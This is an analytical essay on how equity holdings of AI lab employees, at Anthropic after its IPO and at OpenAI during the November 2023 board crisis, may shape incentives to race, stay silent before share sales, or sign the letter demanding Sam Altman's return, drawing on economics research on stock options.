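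Employees can lose money by waiting for a later release. Pau's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* gives the example of the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting employees who had kept theirs. Anthropic's staff gained from waiting in April, but the company was then private and a month away from its next funding round.

### How much Anthropic's staff hold

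The estimate that Anthropic's staff hold about $232 billion starts from the company's filings. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives the ingredients: about 1.8 billion options with an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, less the exercise price of the options, the calculation is

1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion

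which is close to the published figure given the rounding. Paying to exercise the options would cost staff only about $5 billion in total. The options are so far above their exercise price that they behave almost like shares. If the share price fell by 10%, the average option would lose a little over 10% of its value.

A more serious problem is that the $232 billion includes unvested equity. Some of the awards may also belong to former employees. The average of $44 million per current employee is therefore too high an estimate of what they could sell, even without the lock-up.

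Employees' holdings are also spread very unevenly around the average. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees each hold more than $10 million and that 600 early employees each hold more than $100 million. Fore cites a more cautious CNBC figure of at least 400 people with $100 million or more. These are outsiders' estimates, because Anthropic has not published what each employee holds.

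If Hill.com is right that 2,800 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold at least $10 million each, a typical employee has much less than the $44 million average. The 2,800 are slightly more than half the staff, so the median employee would have only a little over $10 million. The other 2,500 could hold at most $25 billion between them. That would leave the 2,800 with at least $207 billion, or 89% of the total, an average of about $74 million each.

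Two colleagues on the same team might have very different amounts at stake in the same decision. If the share price halved, someone with $4 million would lose $2 million, which might be the difference between owning a house and renting one. Someone with $200 million would lose $100 million but could still live the same way. The second person's loss is fifty times larger in dollars, but it is not obvious that they would care more.

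Staff wealth follows the share price, and newspaper valuations of the whole company can mislead here because newspapers count shares in two ways. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion with staff options and other promised shares included. Cameron reports that the valuation briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and "cooled to $1.27 trillion by the close". The closing price of $97.17 was only 13% below the opening price, so most of the difference must come from switching between the two methods.

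The shares held by OpenAI's staff have no daily market price. In June 2026 the company announced that it had filed a prospectus confidentially, which lets regulators see a company's plans before the public does. Later that month, OpenAI was considering delaying the listing because technology stocks were volatile, according to a New York Times report cited by CTech. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI was still private in early December.

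### Before a sale and after it

As a chance to sell shares approaches, the price on one particular day matters more to an employee. But after the sale, the employee has cash that does not depend on the company.

Suppose an engineer has $40 million of vested equity but can't sell it for several years. Bad publicity lowers the company's valuation by 20%, but the valuation recovers within a year, so the engineer loses nothing. Now suppose the company is about to hold a tender offer in which the engineer can sell up to $10 million of equity. If the bad publicity comes just before the company agrees on a price, the units that would have sold for $10 million sell for $8 million, and the engineer doesn't get the other $2 million when the valuation recovers. The engineer could wait for the next tender offer, but the company might not hold one for a long time.

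In a tender offer, an employee selling shares has reason to care about the sale price only until the company and the buyer agree on it. After that, the buyer will pay the same amount even if the company does better, so the employee just needs the sale to go through. The employee has a reason to fear anything that might make the buyer withdraw, such as a scandal or a fight among the company's leaders, but no new reason to want a faster product launch.

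By contrast, nobody has fixed the price at which Anthropic's staff will sell their next 35%, so news just before that release could make them richer or poorer. Spreading the other releases over many dates weakens this effect, because a bad week then lowers the price of only a small part of an employee's total sales.

After a sale, the engineer with $40 million has $10 million in cash, before tax, and $30 million in equity. A permanent 20% fall in the valuation would now cost $6 million instead of $8 million, so the engineer is still heavily exposed. More importantly, the engineer no longer needs the job, and can object to a decision or resign over it without worrying about the mortgage. Resigning would still mean losing unvested equity.

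The limit per person affects how much an employee can reduce their financial stake by selling. An employee with $8 million of vested equity could have sold all of it in October 2025 and had no further financial interest in OpenAI's valuation, apart from any equity still to vest. Someone with $200 million could sell only $30 million and would still have 85% of their wealth in the company. Both could afford to quit, but the second would still have a large financial interest in what happened after they left. Rao is an extreme case, with $74 million in cash before tax and an exposure more than ten times as large.

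Each tender offer makes employees less dependent on the company, but repeated offers can also restore some of that dependence. Smalera describes them as becoming part of the vesting schedule, because staff who have sold once have reason to expect another chance. OpenAI gave current employees priority in its 2024 sale, so anyone thinking of resigning had to consider whether former employees would be able to sell as much next time. An Anthropic engineer who resigns can sell vested shares on Nasdaq as the lock-up releases them, without waiting for the company to find a buyer.

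## When an equity stake becomes a reason to race

Suppose an employee can support releasing a model now or testing it for another three months. On a simple view, the employee favours the faster course if

s × ΔV > c

where s is the fraction of the company that the employee owns, ΔV is the value that speed adds to the company, and c is the dollar value the employee places on the added risk. An engineer who owns 0.01% of a lab would gain $2 million if an early release added $20 billion to its value. If the engineer would accept the extra risk in return for $500,000, the early release is worth it to them. If they would want at least $5 million, it isn't.

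The risk in c covers harm to the employee and to anyone else the employee cares about. The chance that an accident will lower the share price belongs in ΔV. Separating the two helps because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage could destroy at most $1.5 trillion of Anthropic's value at its listing price, so anyone who thought only about their shares would ignore most of the harm.

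Few people would do this calculation before a launch, but it helps identify what would have to be true for equity to make someone race.

### How little one employee gains

The average Anthropic employee's stake of $44 million is about 0.003% of a $1.5 trillion company. An employee whose work added $1 billion to the company's value would gain about $29,000. Nearly all of an employee's gains come from other people's work, and the employee receives them whether or not they contribute anything. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

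Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose to nearly $1.8 trillion on its first day of trading. No employee could have produced that rise by working longer hours. At that day's closing price, the average holding had gained about $7.5 million, roughly 250 times what its owner would gain by single-handedly adding $1 billion to the company's value.

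Fore puts each Anthropic co-founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, or 1.3% of the company, so a co-founder who added $1 billion to the company's value would gain about $13 million. The free-rider problem therefore deters founders from racing much less than it deters other employees, and founders also have far more influence over the company's pace.

Equity can matter even to ordinary staff, because having little influence over a decision shrinks both their financial reason to support a launch and their reason for caution. Suppose a launch would add $100 billion to the company's value, earning an engineer with an average holding $2.9 million, but the engineer considers the risk as bad as losing $5 million. The engineer would be $2.1 million better off if the launch were stopped. If objecting has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping it, objecting is worth $2,100 to the engineer. Without any equity,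 it would be worth $5,000. Equity has more than halved the engineer's reason to object, and $2,100 may not be enough to justify a bad relationship with their manager.

The sums are much larger when an event threatens the whole company. If Anthropic were about to collapse, the average employee would stand to lose all $44 million. One person still couldn't prevent the collapse, but 5,300 people acting together might, and each of them would have a strong reason to try.

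### Whether speed pays

Speed may add less value than staff expect. Google was not the first search engine, and rivals may match a lab's early release within months. If two labs speed up, neither gains much ground, but both take more risk. Labs still feel pressure to race because each compares moving quickly with falling behind. An early release that adds nothing to the valuation can still be worth $50 billion to shareholders if waiting would have lost that much business to a rival.

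An accident can also make speed a bad investment. Suppose an early release adds $50 billion if nothing goes wrong, but has a 5% chance of causing an accident that destroys $500 billion. On average the release adds

0.95 × $50 billion − 0.05 × $500 billion = $22.5 billion

but if the chance of an accident is 10%, it loses $5 billion. At that level of risk, an employee who cared only about money should want to wait, provided they couldn't sell before the accident happened. Two employees with identical shares could therefore disagree about a launch simply because one thinks an accident is twice as likely.

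Some staff believe that their lab is more careful than its rivals and that the world is therefore safer if it stays ahead. They think moving faster reduces risk, so for them c is negative and the rule favours speed even when s is zero.

Plans to give the money away don't remove the financial motive either. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, but a donor who expects each extra $5,000 to save a life has a strong reason to want a higher share price. The motive may last longer in donors, because another $10 million would add little to the comfort of someone who already has $50 million but could fund a lot of charitable work.

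### Whether equity makes people work harder

Equity could affect a lab's pace by changing how hard people work, who joins, who stays, what people say and whether staff act together. Research on ordinary companies offers some evidence on each, but none of it measures racing.

Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether it made sense for companies to use options to motivate middle managers. They used a 2000 National Center for Employee Ownership survey of American companies that offered options to most of their staff. Options are an expensive way to pay people, because most people would rather have $100,000 in cash than options worth $100,000 on average. Oyer and Schaefer calculated how much extra output the options would have to produce to make up for this cost.

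At one company with more than 10,000 employees, a middle manager earned $90,000 and received options worth $272,000, which covered only 0.00011% of the company. To justify the grant, the options would have had to make the manager produce an extra $63,500 a year. The manager's own share of that would have been about seven cents, so the options could have motivated the extra effort only if it cost the manager almost nothing. Oyer and Schaefer put the cost of the effort at 2.3 cents and the cost of the risk the manager bore at $22,600. They found this implausible, because a company that could gain $63,500 from 2.3 cents' worth of effort would surely find a cheaper way to get it, such as asking a supervisor to judge the manager's work and pay a bonus.

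The result was similar at a company with fewer than 50 staff, where an extra $10,200 of output would have required $2.60 of effort. In an earlier draft, Oyer and Schaefer (2001) found that options had trivial effects on the motivation of employees below the top executives in any company with about ten or more workers.

This applies well to everyday effort at AI labs. The average Anthropic employee owns about 27 times as large a fraction of their company as that middle manager does, but would still keep less than $2 of an extra $63,500 in value. Researchers who work 80-hour weeks probably do so for other reasons, such as interest in the work or hope of promotion.

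Oyer and Schaefer allowed for an exception in which options could motivate staff whose actions greatly affected the company's value, took very little effort, and were very hard for the company to observe. The researchers had useful effort in mind, but some kinds of carelessness also meet these conditions. An employee who sees a worrying test result before a launch and decides not to investigate may protect billions of dollars of value for a while. Ignoring the result takes no effort, and nobody may ever find out.

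The same exception could also give employees with equity a reason to be careful. *Employee Stock Options* (Chen, 2025), a review of the research, discusses jobs in which one person's mistake, such as negligence in assembling an aircraft, can ruin everyone else's work. An engineer who expects investors to learn about a flaw before the next chance to sell shares has a financial reason to fix it.

*Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (Hochberg and Lindsey, 2010) studied American listed companies from 1997 to 2004 and found more support for the idea that equity motivates staff. Successful companies might grant more options because they are successful, so Hochberg and Lindsey used employers' tendency to copy the pay of other companies nearby. A software company might grant options because local biotechnology companies do, whatever its own prospects. If such companies later perform better,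 the options are more likely to be the cause.

Hochberg and Lindsey measured each company's incentives by how much its employees' options gained when the share price rose. According to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, a company three-quarters of the way up the ranking on this measure had a return on assets 0.17 percentage points higher than one a quarter of the way up. This small gain appeared only in the half of companies with fewer employees. Hochberg and Lindsey suggest that colleagues in these companies can watch and encourage each other more easily, which reduces free-riding. Chen reports that the effect was also larger in fast-growing companies.

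Anthropic's 5,300 staff are too many to watch each other, but a team of 20 preparing a model for release is small enough to do so. If a delay would cost each of them money, they may press a hesitant colleague to sign off. Hochberg and Lindsey measured profits, so their results don't show whether this kind of pressure makes people careless.

Their estimate is also hard to apply to stakes as large as those at AI labs. Studies of this kind usually measure an employee's incentive as the gain from a 1% rise in the share price. The average employee in their study had an incentive of about $760, and each additional $1,000 raised the return on assets by about 0.4 percentage points. The average Anthropic employee would gain $440,000 from a 1% rise, and extending the estimate that far would imply an absurd increase of 176 percentage points. The effect must level off somewhere, but nobody has studied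 enough people with such large stakes to know where.

Other researchers have found no effect on ordinary staff. David Aboody, Nicole Bastian Johnson and Ron Kasznik studied companies that lowered the fixed price of their options after the share price had fallen, which made nearly worthless options valuable again. If options motivate people, performance should then have improved. According to innovations-report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*, it improved when companies repriced executives' options but not when they repriced those of other employees. The companies they studied were in trouble, though, so the finding may have little bearing on a lab whose valuation is soaring.

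Options may affect staff's risk-taking more than their effort. A 2015 study by Chang and colleagues of 1,394 American high-tech companies, summarised by Chen, found that staff options led to more patents. The effect came mainly from options that gained most from large swings in the share price. An employee whose options are barely worth using has little to lose from a failed gamble and a lot to gain from a successful one. But Anthropic's options behave almost like shares, so their holders would lose heavily if a gamble failed. This incentive to gamble is therefore weak at Anthropic today, except perhaps among people whose options have a much higher fixed purchase price.

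### Who joins and who stays

Equity could speed up a lab without changing anyone's behaviour, by attracting people who already favour speed. A job that pays mostly in stock appeals most to people who expect the stock to rise.

Chen summarises Bergman and Jenter's 2007 study of 2,171 American listed companies between 1993 and 2003. They found that companies granted staff more options after their shares had done well, when staff were likely to be most optimistic. Companies also granted more when their executives were selling their own shares, which suggests the executives thought the price was too high. Bergman and Jenter concluded that companies were taking advantage of over-optimistic staff by paying them in overvalued options instead of cash. Companies with plenty of cash also granted more options, so a shortage of cash was probably not the main reason.

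Oyer and Schaefer's calculations also fit this explanation. They considered an employee who was fairly comfortable with risk and expected the company's shares to rise 25% a year. At 205 of the 216 companies they examined, that employee would have preferred the salary and options to an all-cash package that cost the company the same. An employee who expected a 10% annual rise would usually have preferred cash.

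In an experiment by Hales and colleagues, also in Chen's review, people chose between a fixed wage and pay that depended on a share price. The two had the same expected value, but more optimistic people tended to choose the share-based pay, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes to risk. Those who chose it then did better on difficult tasks. A laboratory task is very different from several years at an AI company, but the experiment shows that a pay offer can attract people with a particular temperament.

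Optimism about a company's shares, however, is different from optimism about safety. Someone could expect AI to be both extremely profitable and extremely dangerous, and might join Anthropic for both reasons. High hopes for the stock don't show poor judgement either, since staff who accepted Anthropic stock before 2026 turned out to be right about it.

Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. This should reduce the number of employees who would race for a higher share price. But it could increase the number who think Anthropic needs to stay ahead for everyone's sake, and they might favour speed just as strongly.

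Equity has a more direct effect on the decision to stay. An engineer who resigns with $10 million of unvested equity loses all of it, however little they influence the company's value. Someone who would barely notice the $29,000 they'd gain by adding $1 billion to the company's value might stay for years to avoid losing $10 million.

Oyer and Schaefer also explain why companies use equity for this purpose instead of promising a cash bonus to people who stay. When an industry does well, its companies' shares rise and rivals offer higher salaries, so staff have more to lose by leaving just when they have the best offers. At the company with more than 10,000 employees, a middle manager who left would have given up about $191,000 in options after a good year for the industry and about $60,000 after a bad one. A fixed cash bonus would have been too small in the good year and unnecessarily large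 in the bad one.

It is unclear whether keeping people makes a lab faster. Experienced researchers probably speed up development, but some of those who stay for the money may be worried about safety and might slow it down from inside. If they left, their replacements might worry less. Unvested equity is also a bigger obstacle to someone who wants to leave the race than to someone who wants to join a rival lab, because the rival may compensate them for the equity they give up, while a university or regulator almost certainly can't.

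### What people say before they sell

A public warning is one of the few ways a single employee could greatly change a company's value. Suppose a well-known Anthropic researcher has an average holding and plans to sell the 35% that comes out of lock-up after the company's annual results. Those shares would be worth about $15.4 million at the listing price. If the researcher published a safety warning just before the sale and the price fell by 5%, they would lose $770,000. For someone who could move the price this much, the free-rider problem does little to weaken the financial incentive to stay silent.

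The best evidence on how an approaching sale affects behaviour concerns chief executives. In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) used data from 2006 to 2010 covering 26,724 quarters of chief executives' tenure at American companies. They looked at how much equity was due to vest each quarter rather than when executives sold shares, which would be misleading because an executive who sees trouble coming may both sell shares and cut investment. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years earlier, so current events were unlikely to have influenced them. Executives tended to sell more when more equity vested.

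Companies cut the growth of their spending on research and equipment in quarters when an unusually large amount of equity vested. When the amount vesting rose by one standard deviation, the reduction was equivalent to 0.2% of the company's assets a year. This was $1.8 million at a company of median size, or 11% of the average rate of investment.

Companies also became more likely to announce good news about their expected profits, but not bad news. Executives' sales were concentrated shortly after such announcements. Companies often let insiders sell only during certain periods, which tend to begin soon after an announcement, so the timing of the sales alone doesn't show that anyone was manipulating the price. But the additional good news suggests that what executives said depended partly on when they could sell.

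Edmans and colleagues considered more innocent explanations. Boards might schedule equity to vest when they expect few good investments, but the result held when the researchers counted only equity granted at least two years earlier, when such a forecast would have been difficult. Executives might also have been cutting waste, but then other costs should have fallen too, and they didn't. Edmans (2019) still acknowledges in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is hard to show that cuts like these reduce a company's long-term value.

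Applying this to staff at AI labs requires some caution, because a chief executive can change a research budget and most engineers can't. The executives in the study also spent less on long-term projects. A lab could do this and still race by moving researchers from safety work with no immediate payoff to a product due next month, to release it sooner.

The findings on good news probably carry over better, because almost anyone can choose what to say. Before a sale, an employee can protect the share price without lying by posting about an impressive result and leaving their doubts until later. Chen also lists whistleblowing among the ethical concerns that staff options raise.

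### Acting together

Staff could influence managers without holding a meeting or signing a letter. *Corporate Governance by Workers* (Zhang and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company with many workers, none of whom can affect its value by working harder. But they can see whether their managers are doing a good job, and part of their pay is unvested equity.

Suppose an engineer expects their unvested equity to be worth $3 million and has an offer worth $2.5 million elsewhere. If poor management cuts the equity's expected value by a quarter, to $2.25 million, the engineer will leave. Many colleagues are making the same comparison, and if they all leave, the managers' own shares lose value. Managers who foresee this have a reason to manage better. There is no free-rider problem because each worker leaves for their own benefit.

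The model depends on the equity being unvested and on staff being paid little enough that the company is worse off when they leave. Both conditions seem plausible for many researchers at AI labs, though a company may lose less when someone leaves if a bidding war has pushed their pay very high.

Zhang and Zhong treat this pressure as a benefit to shareholders because it makes managers work harder. The pressure would be less welcome if shareholders wanted a lab to race. Staff who compare their equity with an outside offer will leave when managers do something that lowers the share price, even if it makes the world safer. A chief executive who wanted to delay a model for six months would have to consider how many researchers might go to a rival whose shares were still rising. Their possible departure would be a reason not to delay, even if they didn't oppose the delay or have any opinion about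 it.

Departures can also cause more departures, which *Worker Runs* (Hoffmann and Vladimirov, 2025) in effect compares to a bank run. When skilled people who are hard to replace leave a company, its prospects get worse, which gives others a reason to leave even if the company was healthy at first. An employee who would happily stay if all their colleagues did may rush to leave when they think the others are going.

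Hoffmann and Vladimirov argue that companies can reduce this risk by paying staff in unvested equity. People who leave forfeit it, so everyone who stays owns a larger part of the company. This would offer only limited protection at Anthropic, where staff equity amounts to about 15% of the company. Even if half the staff left and all their equity was unvested, each remaining share would represent only about 8% more of the company. A similar fall in the company's value would cancel the gain, and losing half its staff would surely cause a larger one.

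The fear of such a run gives staff a great deal of power when they act together. They could use it to demand a slower pace, but their equity makes that demand harder to organise. A slowdown that reduced Anthropic's value by 20% would cost someone with an average holding of $44 million about $8.8 million, while helping to end a crisis that threatened to destroy the company could save them the full $44 million. An organiser would therefore find it much easier to collect signatures for rescuing the company than for slowing it down, unless most staff believed that speed itself threatened the company.

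## Did the pending share sale move OpenAI staff in November 2023?

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought Sam Altman back as chief executive. Many of them were about to sell equity at roughly three times the price investors had paid in the spring, and the sale probably depended on Altman's return. Money is therefore an obvious explanation for the letter, but it is hard to test because loyalty, fear and belief in the mission could also have led people to sign.

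### From the dismissal to the revived sale

That autumn, investors led by Thrive Capital offered to buy OpenAI equity at a valuation of $86 billion. The Information reported that they planned to spend $1 billion, possibly more, though some sellers might be other investors rather than staff. In the previous sale, in April, buyers had spent $300 million at a valuation of $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023). *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that the new offer was due to end at the beginning of December.

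On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The four directors who voted for this were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he resigned as OpenAI's president within hours. The head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers resigned the same day, according to court files that GeekWire examined.

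Sellers had recently been offering private blocks of OpenAI equity at valuations above $100 billion. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, that market dried up on the Friday, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of deals unfinished.

By Saturday evening Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday night Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, told a director that she planned to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft.

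The letter gathered signatures quickly. Shontell reported more than 500 in an article published at 8:39 on Monday morning, San Francisco time. The total had passed 700 by mid-afternoon, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (The Irish Times, 2023). Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier.

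Thrive still wanted to buy, on the assumption that Altman would return, but it had not yet sent any money. The South China Morning Post's source thought his absence could jeopardise the sale, and Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him. A second sale, planned for early 2024 to let early investors cash out, was also in doubt. Late on Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and The Information soon reported that the staff sale was back on track and should close in December.

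### What staff demanded and what Microsoft offered

Staff demanded that every director resign and that Altman and Brockman get their jobs back. They complained about how the board had dismissed Altman, and wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees".

Their threat was less definite than most headlines suggested. The signers wrote that they "may choose to" leave, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. An employee could therefore sign and still stay at OpenAI, whatever the board decided, without breaking a promise.

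They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. While Microsoft was preparing to hire the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella an estimate that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. The texts emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit and were reported by Heath (2026) in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The next day Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised to match the pay of every OpenAI employee who resigned, according to Siegler in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*.

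Scott made that promise on Tuesday, when nearly everyone had already signed. Staff had also heard a verbal promise to match their pay, but thought Microsoft was unlikely to keep it, particularly for equity, according to Best of AI's summary of interviews that Business Insider published in December. Their doubts were reasonable, since $25 billion was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. But Nadella's later testimony suggests that the offer was serious. He acknowledged in court that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*).

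Staff doubted that Microsoft would replace their equity, so Altman's return to OpenAI was better for them financially than a new job with him. It was their best financial outcome because it would save both the sale and the rest of their units. Threatening to leave was a way to press for his return so that they could stay. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat was "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

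The directors could not be sure that staff were bluffing. Toner testified in May 2026 that Microsoft's offer had made the threat of a mass departure much more credible, given Altman more leverage, and changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The offer may therefore have decided the outcome, even though few employees wanted to accept it.

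### How much staff stood to lose

If Thrive's group had spent the full $1 billion on equity held by OpenAI's 770 employees, each employee would have received about $1.3 million on average. But nearly half the staff had joined within the previous year, so they had no vested units to sell. Split among the other 400 or so, $1 billion comes to $2.5 million each. If OpenAI also applied its usual two-year wait, even fewer people could have sold, and each could have received more.

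The sale covered only a small part of what staff held. Lightcap's $25 billion averages about $32 million per employee, even without Sutskever's stake. This figure is rough, and early employees must have held far more than recent ones. Accounts differ on what the $25 billion would have covered. GeekWire describes it as matching pay and unvested equity, while The American Bazaar (2026) mentions salaries and "equity expectations" as well.

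At the $86 billion valuation that staff were expecting in November, their $29 billion of equity would have been about a third of OpenAI. Siegler wrongly compares the $29 billion with the company's valuation in the April sale, which would mean, much less plausibly, that staff owned practically the whole company.

Even so, Lightcap's figures may have been too high. He put Sutskever's vested stake at about $4 billion. OpenAI's valuation then grew roughly tenfold, but Sutskever's holding was worth only about $7 billion in May 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever may have sold some of it, a cap may have limited its growth, or new investors may have diluted it. Lightcap may also have overestimated it while working quickly in a crisis.

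An engineer with $10 million of units might have planned to sell $2 million of them in December. If the sale failed but OpenAI survived, the engineer would have to wait for another sale, perhaps at a lower price. If OpenAI collapsed, the engineer could lose the whole $10 million. This much larger loss would have threatened the engineer even if Thrive had never offered to buy anything. The pending sale could therefore have been unimportant even if equity as a whole was a strong motive.

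Investors had reasons to make OpenAI's collapse look likely. Their stakes gave them no control over the board, and some considered writing their holdings down to zero. The South China Morning Post's report suggests they hoped this would push the directors to resign. Thrive may have wanted Altman back out of ordinary caution about a company whose leaders had just left, but its preference also gave staff who wanted to sell shares a reason to press for his return.

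It is unclear who wrote the letter. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft it. Business Insider reported that the drafters were long-serving employees with the most influence and the most money at stake. Both accounts may be true, and both suggest that people with a lot to lose organised the letter. They reveal much less about the hundreds of people who signed it.

### Who should have signed, and when

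Each possible motive would have led somewhat different people to sign at somewhat different times.

| Main motive | Who should sign | When they should sign |
|---|---|---|
| The pending sale | People with vested units, much more than recent recruits | As soon as they think the sale is in danger |
| All their equity | Almost everyone, with large holders the most eager | When collapse looks likely |
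| Loyalty to Altman | People who admire him, whatever they hold | Immediately after the dismissal |
| The board's failure to explain | People who object to the process, including some critics of Altman | After the board refuses to give reasons |
| Peer pressure | Doubters as well as supporters | After most of their colleagues |
| Fear of collapse | Critics of Altman, and people with nothing to sell | When a mass departure looks likely |
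| Belief in the mission | People who think OpenAI's survival, or Altman's leadership, serves the mission | After comparing the alternatives |

A complete list of signers, showing when each person joined the company and when they signed, would distinguish between several of these explanations. Without one, the best evidence is the totals, a few people whose positions are known, and what staff said later.

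### The people with nothing to sell

Employees who could not sell anything in December were almost as likely to sign as those who could, or perhaps just as likely. About 370 employees had joined too recently to have any vested units, and only 23 people in the whole company had not signed by Monday night. Even if all 23 were recent recruits, 347 of the 370 (94%) signed.

This is strong evidence that the sale did not directly motivate most recent recruits, but weaker evidence that equity in general did not. Someone who received $1 million of units in April 2023 could expect them to be worth nearly $3 million at the new price if they stayed long enough for the units to vest. They stood to lose a lot if OpenAI ceased to exist, even though they would gain nothing from the December sale.

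The sale could also have influenced recruits indirectly. If 50 senior employees, each expecting several million dollars in December, had organised the letter and asked everyone else to sign, recent recruits might have signed because people they respected had. The totals would look the same, even though the sale had prompted the whole campaign.

The timing does little to settle whether the sale influenced staff. Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. This was before most of the press reports that the sale was in danger. But an employee who expected to receive $2 million in two weeks could have realized without those reports that dismissing the chief executive might put off the buyers.

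The most direct evidence that money influenced staff comes from the Business Insider interviews. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. Wccftech's summary of the interviews lists the tender offer among the benefits that staff would have missed by moving to Microsoft. The interviews took place after Altman had returned, when staff had less need to appear united, so they may have been franker than during the crisis. But the sources were anonymous, and nobody knows how many colleagues agreed with them.

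Sutskever is a counterexample, because he had one of the largest stakes in OpenAI and still voted to dismiss Altman. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he testified that on the day after the dismissal he was "not concerned" about losing his equity. His lawyer stopped him from saying what he thought the equity was worth.

Admitting to a financial motive would probably have embarrassed him, so his denial deserves some caution. His vote is better evidence than his testimony, but it doesn't prove that he knowingly risked $4 billion. He also testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal. If so, he probably did not realise when he voted that the dismissal might destroy the company.

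The pending sale probably made some people more eager to sign and may have motivated some of the organisers. Most staff would probably have signed without it, since many people who had nothing to sell also signed. The broader claim that staff wanted to protect all their equity is harder to dismiss, because almost everyone had some.

### Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board

The Friday resignations are the best evidence of loyalty. Brockman, Pachocki and the others left before Microsoft had publicly offered anyone a job, and they put their unvested units at risk. They may have expected to join Altman in a new company and receive equity there, but they could not have known what it would be worth. But only a few people resigned, and those who only signed a letter risked much less.

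Murati's conduct suggests that not everyone who signed the letter demanding Altman's return did so out of loyalty to him. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati. She nevertheless tried to rehire Altman and signed the letter. She may have changed her mind about him, or she may have thought that OpenAI needed him despite his faults.

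Altman and Brockman may also have encouraged staff to take their side. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of the two men calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account was second-hand, but if the reports were accurate, some of the support for Altman came from organised persuasion.

The directors made this persuasion easier by giving almost no reasons for firing Altman. Staff complained about this in the letter, as Shontell reported, and Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either. But the directors did have specific concerns. In her deposition, which Heath quotes, McCauley agreed that these included Altman's claim that a safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4. The directors were also concerned that he had not told them about ChatGPT before its release.

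It is unclear whether staff would have refused to sign if they had known this, because the directors did not publish their evidence during the crisis. Murati had seen much of it and still signed, which suggests that some others would have too. Staff also signed despite Shear's promise of an independent investigation into the dismissal, but he made that promise at about the time the letter began to spread, so they had little chance to consider it.

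Anger at the board could also have come from the other motives. An employee worried about a $10 million holding would have been angry with directors who endangered it for no stated reason, and could honestly have told a reporter that the problem was the board's process.

### Pressure from colleagues

Nadella announced around midnight that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft, and staff referred to Microsoft's job offers in their letter. They therefore probably collected the first 500 signatures in less than nine hours, most of them overnight. People who signed that quickly had either made up their minds over the weekend or not thought about it for long.

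The remaining 250 or so signed later on Monday, when most staff had already signed. They are the most likely to have signed under pressure. In the Business Insider interviews, some employees said they had felt pressure to sign. Colleagues were also posting "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, and Altman replied to several of them with heart emojis. Both staff and Altman, who might soon be their boss again, could see who was showing support.

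Some people may have signed late because they were asleep, so a late signature doesn't prove reluctance. Peer pressure is a poor explanation for the first few hundred signatures, because the earliest signers had no majority to follow, but it may explain why the total reached 97% rather than 80%. If so, the last 130 or so signatures are weak evidence of what staff wanted, and the near-unanimity is less impressive than it looks.

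### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

The best first-hand evidence supports fear of collapse as the explanation. In the deposition extracts that Heath published, Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he gave the same reason at the trial in May 2026 and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. He also told the court that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI.

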